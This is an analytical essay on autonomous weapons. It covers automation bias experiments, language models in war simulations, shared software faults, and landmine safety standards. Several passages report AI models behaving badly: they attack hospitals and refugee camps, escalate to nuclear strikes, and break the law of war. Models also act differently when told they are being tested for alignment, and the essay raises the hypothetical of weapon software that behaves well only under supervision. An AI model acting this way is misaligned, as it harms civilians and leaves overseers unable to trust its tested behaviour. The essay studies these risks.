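The robot's accuracy was 50% because it contradicted right and wrong answers equally often. The middle row averages the rounds in which the robot agreed and those in which it disagreed.

The robot clearly made people worse at the task. But the right comparison for an autonomous weapon is between the last two rows, which show what happens when the machine decides without a person. By that comparison, the person was a weak safeguard in the first experiment and hardly any safeguard in the second.

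The robot's appearance made little difference. People trusted a robot in the room no more than the same robot on a screen. A plain machine that displayed its verdict as text changed people's minds 65% of the time, compared with 68% for a talking humanoid. On average, participants in the second experiment rated the robots' ability to do the task 3.8 out of 5, and their own 2.9.

Participants still used some judgment. Those who changed their answer had been less confident in it than those who kept theirs. Participants were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which is appropriate if killing civilians is the worse mistake.

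Holbrook and colleagues' task was mostly a memory test. Once the symbol had gone, participants could not check whether they or the robot was right. The researchers did not intend the task to resemble how armed forces identify targets.

### Friend or enemy?

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

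People changed their answers 23% of the time. After advice from an AI, the estimated probability that they would do so was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people with a little knowledge of AI are the most likely to overestimate it.

That may be right, but the differences are modest, and these figures include good changes as well as bad ones. Participants also had reason to doubt themselves and take advice, because they could barely do the task. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 2.5.

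The descriptions of the advisers' training had surprisingly little effect. Some participants read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, and others that it was still being tested and trained. Those who read the first description were less than two percentage points more likely to change their answer. If operators respond this weakly, an army can't rely on a line in the manual to get them to trust a weapon the right amount.

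### Are soldiers harder to fool?

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

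Cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of all trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. These percentages understate how likely each group was to follow wrong advice, because they include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

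Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested their adviser was. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but they can't show that it does. The cadets were already much better at the task, scoring 77% during practice against the comparison group's 52%. They also took the test in 2025, three years after the comparison group, when far more people had used AI. And they were students tested in a classroom, so the study doesn't show how operators would perform at the end of a night shift.

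The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust of AI a much bigger problem than excessive trust. This figure is hard to accept, because the number of trials matches the number of all easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the participant. About half of that advice was correct, so participants would have had to reject roughly 90% of the correct advice. More likely, many of them had already given the right answer and kept it.

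Kahn and colleagues give the *Vincennes* as a real example of such distrust, saying that the crew rejected Aegis's identification of the Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner. But according to the Pentagon's investigators, Aegis couldn't recognise types of aircraft.

Evidence from other fields also suggests that automation bias depends on the task and the people doing it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. It was strongest where paid online participants did unfamiliar tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. It was much weaker, or absent, where experts did something close to their normal work. This is encouraging about well-trained crews, but less so about the Patriot crews of 2003, who operated the system professionally and had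 learned to trust it.

### Advice about whom to sacrifice

Operators may also have to make moral judgements, such as how many civilian deaths a target is worth. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 American military cadets who had spent three months working with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre.

At the end, the cadets faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose among five options that traded soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. Saving all the civilians would result in six million deaths in total, while saving all the soldiers would result in four million. The adviser recommended minimising total deaths by sacrificing the civilians. About half of each group changed their choice (20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human one).

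The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians even if more people died overall. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice, 28 changed it again, and 16 returned to their original choice.

The robot and the human seem to have been equally persuasive, but the groups were so small that the data are compatible with a difference of 25 percentage points in either direction. Every group also received advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds only because they were asked again. Still, it is worrying that so many changed their minds twice within minutes without learning any new facts. A commander in a hurry might give the most weight to whichever consideration the software mentioned last.

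### When is a person a good safeguard?

Changing your mind when a machine disagrees with you isn't always a mistake. Suppose that a person is right with probability *h*, the machine is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree about whether a target is an enemy, the probability that the machine is right is

*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)].

The participants in Holbrook's first experiment were right 72% of the time. When they disagreed with a random robot (*a* = 0.5), the formula gives a 28% chance that the robot was right, so they should have trusted themselves. If the robot had been right 90% of the time, that chance would have been 78%, and they should have deferred to the robot. If it had been right 99% of the time, the chance would have been 97%.

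If a machine is much more accurate than its operator, and the operator has no further information, the sensible policy is to approve everything the machine proposes. But then human approval prevents no mistakes. Approval is useful when the operator knows something the machine doesn't, as the crew of the F-15E did when they saw a church steeple on their screen. Training operators to be more sceptical won't help much if the screen shows only the machine's conclusion.

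Accurate machines may also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. In the robot and aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time. An army would not field a weapon that unreliable, so its operators would see far fewer mistakes and might be less ready for them.

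Participants also had to commit to an answer before they heard the machine's. Operators of real weapons often see the machine's label first, which may make it harder to judge independently. For both reasons, the experiments may underestimate how often operators would miss a mistake. But a trained crew with several minutes and a second source of information could do much better than a volunteer with ten seconds.

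There is little reliable evidence about how carefully people check targets in war. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes officers who approved an AI system's targets in as little as 20 seconds, mainly by confirming a demographic characteristic, without understanding how the system had classified the person. Kahn and colleagues think similar reports about Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza, were probably wrong. They say the choice of targets reflected how much confidence commanders required before an attack. If so, the mistakes came from a deliberate policy, and a more attentive operator following it would have made them too.

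### Language models at war

Most tests of AI in simulated wars use language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, which learns from enormous amounts of text and answers in text. Drones like the one that hit the apartment building in Zaporizhzhia use much narrower software, which learns to recognise objects in camera images and does not decide whether to start a war.

Tests of language models are relevant to how attacks are planned. The American military has been paying companies to build planning tools that use these models. One prototype, Thunderforge, would draft operational plans and simulate their consequences. A language model might propose a target, a person might approve it, and a drone with a simple vision system might hit it.

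*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) studied escalation in simulated nuclear crises, with three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, playing the leaders of opposing countries. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did happen, and the models showed little sign of the taboo that has kept human leaders from using nuclear weapons since 1945. Threats more often provoked the other side than made it comply. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw.

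This resembles the "flash war" that worries Scharre, except that the danger came from the models' choices rather than their reaction speed. It would be a good reason to keep such models away from decisions about nuclear weapons. We can't infer from it how often a real crisis would escalate, because a model in a game faces no real consequences and may have learned from fiction and strategy books how crises are supposed to go.

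In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) studied which targets models chose. He adapted a 2024 simulation that Rivera and colleagues had used to study escalation. Each of his 90 simulations had six imaginary countries, all controlled by the same model, in a conflict that lasted 14 turns. On each turn, each country chose three actions from a list of 30. The list ranged from sending a message to striking an airbase, and included five attacks on purely civilian targets, such as a hospital and a refugee camp.

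All three models attacked civilian targets. The worst did so in 20 of its 30 simulations and the best in five.

| Model | Civilian targets attacked per simulation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 to 4.9 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 0.4 to 2.6 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 1.7 |

Only the difference between LLaMA and Gemini is too large to attribute to chance. The models also became less restrained as the conflict went on. Drinkall used past attacks to estimate the deaths from each strike on a civilian or partly civilian target, and the average estimate rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

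Any deliberate attack on a refugee camp is alarming, but even LLaMA chose a civilian target in only about 1.4% of its 252 choices per simulation (six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns). A model choosing at random would have done so 42 times, or about 17% of the time. The list may also have prompted attacks that a model wouldn't have proposed by itself. Drinkall tested only models, so the results can't show whether human officers with the same list would have done better.

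### Knowing the law and obeying it

*ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 20 language models on military rules and found that they answered between 81% and 95% of its questions correctly. The models rarely refused to answer, but their refusals often concerned serious matters, such as when the rules allowed an attack or how to treat detainees.

AI models also refuse most requests that are obviously illegal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave eight models 322 requests designed to get them to break international humanitarian law, for example by advising on how to target civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the requests, and the best refused over 98%.

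GPT-4o answered 95% of the *ARMOR* questions correctly and, in the other test, was among the models that refused over 98% of unlawful requests. Yet in Drinkall's simulations it attacked an average of 1.5 civilian targets per conflict. The studies may have used different versions of the model, but the contrast suggests that a model can answer questions about a rule correctly, refuse requests to break it, and still break it while pursuing another goal over many turns.

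*WARBENCH* (2026), which tested models on 136 military scenarios, found something similar. Every model broke the law of war in some scenarios, and how often a model refused to answer did not predict how well it complied when it did. Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of the violations and attacks on protected sites for 27%. The models available only through their companies' own services refused every scenario connected with the Arab-Israeli conflict, which looks more like avoiding a controversial subject than understanding the law.

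These results bear on the idea that machines could refuse unlawful orders. A ruler who typed "massacre the protesters" might well be refused, but he could instead ask for a plan to clear a square within an hour and leave the model to work out how. A soldier might realise that such an order could end in a massacre. *Law-Following* warns that refusals may not last when people rephrase their requests, spread them over a long conversation or give the model more freedom to act.

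Many of these models are old. GPT-4o, for example, came out in 2024, and later models may apply the rules better. But an army that builds a planning tool around one model may use it for years, so the results for old models could still apply to equipment in service.

### Behaving well for the examiner

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including several of 2026's strongest, to imagine leading a country that could start a war to force another government to change its policy. Each scenario described the chance of success, support at home, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost as either high or low. He gave the models every combination ten times, and they rated their willingness to start the war from 0 to 100.

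The 20 models' average score for willingness to fight was 20.7. Chupilkin then added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" at the beginning. The average fell to 7.3, and every model's score dropped. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models, while with it, civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to the chance of success and to support at home. The weight they gave to civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall.

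Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were trying to deceive anyone. The sentence may have acted as a hint about which answer he wanted, much as a recent ethics lesson shows soldiers which answers are expected on a questionnaire. Whatever the reason, an army that announces a safety test may measure behaviour that it won't get in use. It would be better to test the model with and without such cues and see how much the answers change.

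Colijn and Podar describe a more extreme possibility, in which a weapon's software learns to behave well under supervision and then behaves differently in war. They have no data on this. Chupilkin's experiment shows that models can respond to the mention of a test, which is one part of that scenario, but it doesn't show that they have hidden goals.

A drone's vision software can do better in tests than in the field. Colijn and Podar explain that developers commonly divide their data at random, train the software on one part and test it on the other. If all the pictures come from the same front in the same summer, the test pictures will closely resemble the training pictures. The software could then score 98% and still do badly when snow falls. Developers can get a more realistic result by keeping all the pictures from one place or season for the test, but they still can't test the software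 on disguises the enemy hasn't invented yet.

### Trials with real machines

Real machines have to cope with wind, engine trouble and dirty lenses, which simulations often leave out. AI software has flown the X-62A, a modified American F-16, in mock combat against a crewed fighter. Pilots on board the X-62A could take over if something went wrong.

Such a trial can be good evidence that software can control a fast aircraft near another one. But a clean safety record is the result of the software and the pilots together. Suppose, as an invented example, that the software starts 20 dangerous manoeuvres in 1,000 practice fights and the pilots stop 19 of them. The trial would record one accident, although the software alone might have caused 20. To estimate the risk without pilots, engineers need to know how often the pilots took over and what would probably have happened if they hadn't. Some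 of those interventions will have been unnecessary, so counting them all as accidents would overstate the risk.

A mock dogfight also doesn't test target identification, which is the hardest part of many attacks. The other aircraft is always the opponent, so the software doesn't have to tell it apart from an airliner. Ukraine's September test of guided drones didn't test identification either, because each pilot picked out the vehicle and the software only had to hit it.

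In 2023, a US Air Force officer described a thought experiment in which an AI-controlled drone killed its operator because he kept stopping it from attacking. The story spread as the result of a simulation, though none had been run. It is reasonable to test whether a weapon might resist an order to stop, but this story isn't evidence that any weapon has done so.

### What the companies and the Pentagon say

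In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that current AI isn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic knows a lot about how its models fail, and it has some reason not to say this because it sells AI to the American military. But it also has a reputation for caution to protect, and would share the blame if a weapon built on Claude killed the wrong people.

The claim is most convincing for language models like Anthropic's own. The Harpy finds and attacks radars without one, so its safety depends on other things.

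The US Department of Defense hasn't accepted a general rule against autonomous weapons and relies instead on the testing and review in its directive. The department has an interest in keeping its options open and in reassuring the public, and it holds most of the test results that could show whether its confidence in that testing and review is justified.

The Pentagon could be right to approve only weapons that pass a demanding test even if Anthropic is right that today's models would fail one. The two positions would conflict if the test were too easy, and outsiders can't judge that without seeing what the weapon had to do and how often it failed.

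### From the laboratory to the battlefield

Laboratory results are more useful for comparing two ways of doing something than for predicting how many mistakes an army will make. The rates at which people follow a machine's bad advice in experiments, such as 58% or 8%, may not hold for real operators. But if one screen design halves the number of missed mistakes among volunteers, it is worth trying on soldiers.

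Making people think before they see the machine's answer may reduce excessive trust in AI. Holbrook and colleagues mention an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that encouraged careful thinking had this effect. They suggest that a pause for deliberation, or advice that appears only on request, might also help with decisions about whether to kill. Their own participants answered before hearing from the robot and still changed their answers most of the time, so answering first may not be enough. People probably also need evidence they can go back to when the machine disagrees.

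Armed forces could test this in realistic exercises by secretly adding wrong targets to the operators' screens. One group would see the machine's label straight away, and the other would have to make its own judgement first. The wrong targets should be rare, since an operator who expects every second label to be wrong will be unusually alert. That makes the test slow, because if one target in 200 is wrong, an operator has to check about 20,000 targets to meet 100 wrong ones. Catching 90 of those 100 would mean a true catch rate between about 82% and 95%, and that range would apply only to the kinds of mistakes the testers thought to include.

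Simulated wars can reveal behaviour that would rule a model out, such as attacking hospitals. They are much less useful for certifying that a model is safe, because passing depends on which situations the testers imagined and, as Chupilkin found, on how they introduced the test. Trials with real machines have a similar limit, because even an opponent told to cheat will not usually try as hard as one whose life depends on it, and showing that a failure rate is very low can require thousands of successful trials.

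Human approval gets its best results in tasks where people can check the machine's answer and have time to do so. A team choosing a building to attack the next day could work this way, but the crew of a short-range air defence system could not, because they have only seconds to decide.

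## One design in many copies: shared faults and shared repairs

When a trial or an accident exposes a fault in a weapon's software, engineers can correct it once and send the new version to every copy. An army, by contrast, has to retrain its soldiers in groups, some learn more than others, and the experienced ones eventually leave. Lessons can also fail to spread, as happened with what American troops in Iraq learned about checkpoints. Easy repair is probably the best reason to think Bogosian is right about centralised standards and control. But identical weapons also share their faults, including those nobody has found yet.

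### One repair for every copy

Suppose an army flies 1,000 identical drones once a day, and a software fault makes a drone attack the wrong target on one flight in 10,000. The first mistake should come after about ten days. If engineers fix every drone within a week of that mistake, the fault will cause one or two mistakes in total.

Now suppose 1,000 pilots fly the missions instead, and each has a different bad habit that causes a wrong attack on one flight in 10,000. The army retrains each pilot who makes a mistake, but retraining one pilot doesn't correct the habits of the other 999. It can expect about 36 mistakes in the first year. The pilots would make fewer mistakes if these had a common cause, such as a confusing display, because the army could then fix the display for everyone.

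The drones' advantage disappears if nobody notices the first mistake or pays for the repair. A Pentagon task force on the Patriot, cited by Scharre, found that the system's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft "performed very poorly" in 2003 and contributed to the loss of the British Tornado. Many training exercises had already revealed the problem, and the task force was puzzled that it had never attracted enough support for a proper fix.

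The example also assumes that the drones encounter the fault one at a time, so that one drone's mistake is a warning about the rest. The eight F-22s whose computers shut down at the International Date Line crossed it together, so there was no such warning.

### When every copy fails at once

A common-cause failure occurs when many units fail at once because they share a fault. Scharre's example is the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. In 2011 an earthquake cut off its power, and the backup generators started as designed. Then tsunami waves over 40 feet high came over the 30-foot flood walls and disabled 12 of the plant's 13 generators, most of which were on low ground.

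He fears something similar in a fleet of autonomous weapons. A software flaw in one weapon is likely to exist in every identical weapon, so he thinks armies should consider the combined damage that all the copies in use could do. The worst result would be "mass fratricide", with large numbers of weapons attacking their own side. Even weapons that never fired could cause serious trouble if they stopped responding to commands, because troops would have to treat the area around them like a minefield.

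Some invented numbers show how much shared faults matter. An army sends out 1,000 weapons, each with a 1% chance of failing on a mission. On average, 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 of them fail. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is

√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1,

so most missions have between 4 and 16 failures. More than 30 weapons would fail on only about one mission in 16 million. The chance that all 1,000 fail is 0.01 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, which is zero for any practical purpose.

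Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to allow for shared causes. It splits each weapon's failure probability, *p*, into a share β that comes from causes affecting every weapon at once and a remainder that affects weapons separately. If a tenth of the probability is shared, then

chance that all the weapons fail together = β*p* = 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

chance that a given weapon fails separately = (1 − β)*p* = 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009.

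On 999 missions out of 1,000, there is no shared failure and about nine weapons fail. On the remaining mission, all 1,000 do. The average is therefore

0.999 × 9 + 0.001 × 1,000 ≈ 10.

| Share of failure probability common to all weapons (β) | Average failures per mission | Typical failures when there is no shared failure | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | Practically zero |
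| 1% | 10 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 1 in 200 |

An army that knew only the average accident rate couldn't tell these fleets apart. Its own records could even make the more dangerous fleets look safer. With β at 10%, it would have a 61% chance of completing 500 missions without a shared failure. Its recorded failure rate over those half a million flights would then be about 0.9%, slightly better than the true 1%. But because a shared failure affects the whole fleet at once, those flights provide only 500 trials for estimating how often one occurs. By the rule of three, the chance of a shared failure could still be as high as 0.6% per mission.

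Losing 1,000 weapons at once is usually worse than losing ten on each of 100 missions. An army can replace ten weapons and investigate what happened, but losing all 1,000 in one day might lose it a battle. If the failing weapons all attack friendly troops at the same time, nobody can ground the rest after the first mistake.

The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every weapon. A real fault might affect only the weapons that fly through fog, or only those near a certain type of radar. β is also hard to estimate for a new weapon, since an army may have no record of a shared failure until a disastrous one occurs.

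### Do people make the same mistakes?

Scharre argues that people's differences protect an army from failures on this scale. He thinks thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. In 1988, for instance, the captains of the *Vincennes* and the *Sides* had the same radar data but made different decisions.

But people's errors aren't independent either, because flaws in shared training, orders or intelligence can mislead all the soldiers who rely on them. The Patriot crews of 2003 had all learned to trust their system. The outdated database entry for the school in Minab could have misled any planner who relied on it.

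Experiments on recognising pictures give some idea of how often people make the same errors. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared people with neural networks, the kind of software that many drones use to recognise objects. Both had to name the objects in altered pictures, such as silhouettes, which the people saw for a fifth of a second. The researchers measured how often two observers were right or wrong on the same pictures, using

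κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A κ of 0 means a pair's errors overlap no more than chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means both fail on exactly the same pictures. The average κ for pairs of people was 0.32 in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020). At that κ, two people who are each right 75% of the time would both be wrong on about 12% of pictures, compared with 6% if their errors were independent.

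In all three of the experiments with altered pictures, Geirhos and colleagues found that the neural networks had even more errors in common than people did, even when the networks had different designs. They had all learned from the same collection of images, which may be part of the reason. Two copies of the same network would normally make identical mistakes on identical pictures, so Scharre seems to be right that people differ more than machines do.

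People and networks, by contrast, shared almost no more errors than chance predicts in two of the three experiments. This is a good reason to have a person check a machine's targets, provided the person can see enough to judge independently. The advantage may be shrinking, though. *LAION-C* (2025) reports κ values of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and newer vision models. It presents this as evidence that people and machines still make quite different mistakes, but the top of that range is above the 0.32 found between people. The two figures come from different pictures, so the comparison is rough.

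### Twenty-seven programs for one interceptor

One possible remedy is to have separate teams write different programs for the same task and use the output that most of the programs agree on. If three programs each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same case about three times in a million.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested this idea on a simple anti-missile program, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions without discussing them with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

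Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases where eight failed. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 shared failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Even the most experienced programmer of such systems made several of the same mistakes as other people. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They caution that their result comes from one small program and doesn't prove that voting is useless.

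In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the failures came from the same geometry error, which appeared in different programming languages and in programs by AI systems from different companies.

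Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 in a million cases for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence for using several versions. However, if the programs had failed independently, groups of three would have averaged about 0.3 failures. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Discarding it would have reduced the single-program average to about 173, so an army might get most of the benefit from better testing.

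### Would a different AI model help?

An army could instead use AI models from several companies. The evidence on whether they make different mistakes comes mostly from language models answering questions, so it is only a rough guide to drones.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern when AI models judged other models' answers. On one benchmark, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from a single company did (average correlations of 0.42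 and 0.40). The correlation between leading models and weaker, openly available ones was only 0.07, though the contrast was less clear on another benchmark.

This makes a good second opinion hard to find. A model that makes different mistakes may also make more of them, and adding models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For over 98% of the questions, at least one of the 15 had the right answer, but the vote often didn't select it.

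Human errors may be more varied than AI errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models, and cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Knowing how often pairs of models fail together isn't enough to predict how often all of them will. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on maths problems. All 67 failed the same 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted, or 5.2%. Statistical models based on the errors that pairs shared predicted only about 2%. The true rate is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, but an army that checked its weapon designs in pairs could likewise underestimate the risk of all of them failing together.

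Using several designs has disadvantages too. If the army in the example replaced its 1,000 weapons with 500 each of two unrelated designs, a shared failure would disable only half the fleet. But such failures would happen about twice as often, because either design could have one. The army would also have fewer trials for testing each design. If it can run 30,000 trials, it can show that a single design fails less often than about once in 10,000 attacks. If it divides those trials among ten designs, it can only show that each fails less often than about once in 1,000.

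A centralised standard can require different designs to pass the same test, so it doesn't have to make every weapon identical. But the standard itself may contain a fault. Ron and colleagues traced some failures to an ambiguous passage in the instructions that every AI system had received. A badly written rule about what counts as a hostile aircraft could similarly affect weapons that share no software.

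### Repairs that cause new faults

A repair can introduce a new fault, and sending the repair to everyone spreads that fault as quickly as it removes the old one. This has happened with instructions to people. The standby order that followed the first Patriot shootdown of 2003 helped cause the second. The attack on the *Stark* led to looser rules for firing, and the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner the following year.

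Software updates carry the same risk. If a weapon gets an update every month and each update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, there is a 21% chance that at least one will do so within two years.

Armies can reduce this risk by updating a few weapons first. If a new fault shows up on 1% of flights, 300 flights have a 95% chance of revealing it. Ten drones, each flying once a day, could complete those flights in a month, but the other 990 drones would keep the old fault during that month. That delay might be acceptable in peacetime but would be far too long against an enemy who has just found a way to make the drones miss. A small trial would also probably miss a fault that appears only in unusual conditions, like the one at the date line.

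### Hijacking and lost links

Enemies have more reason to look for weaknesses in a design that many weapons share. An enemy who finds a disguise that fools one weapon can use it against every copy until somebody notices. Soldiers fall for tricks too, but some may become suspicious and warn the others.

Bogosian argues that remotely controlled weapons are easier to hijack than autonomous ones because they depend on a channel that carries orders. He also expects armies to avoid weapons that an enemy could take over, since the armies themselves would be the likely victims.

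He is probably right about weapons that receive no orders in flight. The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for contacting an operator, so they would have been hard to hijack by radio, but their own operators couldn't call them back. An autonomous weapon that its owners can recall or update has a channel that an intruder could also use, and the American directive requires many such weapons to be quickly reprogrammable. Someone who broke into the update system might change the behaviour of the whole fleet, whereas an intruder on a pilot's link might take over one drone. Hijackings could therefore be rarer with autonomous weapons but do much more damage. The update system would also let an abusive commander control the fleet without having to break in.

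A lost communications link can affect many weapons at once even if nobody takes control of them, as happens when jamming cuts off piloted drones in Ukraine. Autonomous weapons are less vulnerable to this, which is one of the main reasons armies want them.

A supervisor can stop an autonomous weapon only while the communications link between them works. If 1,000 weapons use the same network, one outage can prevent supervisors from stopping any of them. Designers have to decide in advance what the weapons will do then. If the weapons stop, an enemy can disable the fleet by jamming the network, and if they continue, nobody can correct a mistake. Designers could let each weapon continue for a few minutes within a small area and then stop, which would limit the damage it could do without making it useless as soon as the link fails.

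## What earlier weapon-safety standards achieved

Governments have set common safety standards for weapons before, which provides some evidence of how well such standards work. Landmines are a close precedent for autonomous weapons because they too attack without anyone deciding to at the time. A mine explodes under whoever steps on it, even if the soldiers who laid it have left the country.

### Mines that destroy themselves

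An ordinary mine can stay live for years after a war ends. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) tightened an international agreement on mines, partly to limit how long they remain dangerous. The strictest limits apply to anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% of these may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must also have a backup that disables it, for example by running down its battery, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. Anti-personnel mines laid by hand must generally meet the same limits unless the army marks, fences and guards the area. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need such devices only "to the extent feasible".

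If 10% of the mines fail to destroy themselves, the backup can fail in only 1% of those to keep the overall failure rate at 1 in 1,000. An army that scattered 10,000 mines could leave 1,000 live after a month but only 10 after four months. Running down the battery is a good backup because a mine that needs its battery to explode becomes safer when the battery dies.

These limits are precise, but the protocol doesn't require anyone to check them. Showing directly that no more than 1 in 1,000 mines still works after 120 days would take a test of about 3,000 mines with no survivors, by the rule of three. The protocol only calls for its parties to meet every year, report on their own progress and consult each other about problems. The United States had wanted an effective way to verify compliance, according to a US Congress report. Instead, the United Nations Office at Geneva publishes countries'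 reports about themselves in its *CCW Amended Protocol II Database*.

The United Nations' *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996* lists 106 parties, but outsiders can't tell how many have mines that meet the limits. Countries could also postpone the self-destruction rules for up to nine years for mines they already had, as Belarus did in 2004, according to the Dutch government's treaty records. The protocol requires anti-personnel mines to give off as strong a signal as eight grams of iron. This rule is much easier to check, because anyone with a mine and a metal detector can test it.

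The best field evidence comes from before the protocol. American forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, according to *Military Operations* (2002), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The Pentagon claimed that 99.99% of such mines destroy themselves, which would have left about 12 duds. A contractor found 1,977 in one of the seven sectors of Kuwait that needed clearing, according to POGO, a watchdog group in Washington.

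If those were the only duds, the failure rate was 1.7%, about 170 times the claimed rate but well within the protocol's 10% limit. If the other six sectors each had as many, the rate was nearly 12%, above the limit. The Department of Defense replied that GAO's draft contained factual inaccuracies, and GAO answered that the department had offered no figures of its own.

Some American commanders were reluctant to use these mines where their own troops might have to go, partly because more of the mines had failed than expected. This is good evidence for Bogosian's view that armies avoid weapons that endanger their own soldiers. But the commanders' caution protected civilians only where American troops also expected to go.

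The United States still applies the self-destruction standard. In December 2025, the Pentagon removed geographical limits on the use of mines but kept a rule that all its mines must be designed to destroy themselves within 30 days (Department of War, 2025). It also told the services to keep checking that stored mines would still self-destruct reliably.

Many other countries joined a treaty that bans anti-personnel mines completely, although some have recently left it, as Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports. A ban is easier to check than a limit on the failure rate, because a single anti-personnel mine in an army's stores can be evidence of a violation, whereas a single mine still live after 120 days might be the permitted 1 in 1,000.

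### The bomblet with a failure rate of 1%

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that scatters many small bombs, called bomblets. Bomblets that don't explode can kill people who find them years later. In the 2000s, some governments proposed a treaty that would still allow bomblets with a self-destruct device or a failure rate below 1%. Their model was the M85, an Israeli bomblet with a second fuze that is supposed to set it off if the main one fails on impact.

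Israel fired M85s into southern Lebanon in 2006. King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, used clearance work there to estimate how many had failed, and compared the estimate with test results.

| Source of the figure | M85 bomblets that failed |
|---|---|
| British assumption, Iraq 2003 | 0.74% |
| Norwegian tests, 2006 | 1.11% |
| British tests in Norway, 2005 | 2.3% |
| Estimate from a bomb-disposal expert's account, Iraq 2003 | 4–8% |
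| Three sites in Lebanon, 2006 | 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% |

Britain fired 102,802 of these bomblets in Iraq. At the failure rate its commanders assumed, about 760 would have been left unexploded on the ground, compared with between 4,000 and 8,000 at a rate of 4–8%.

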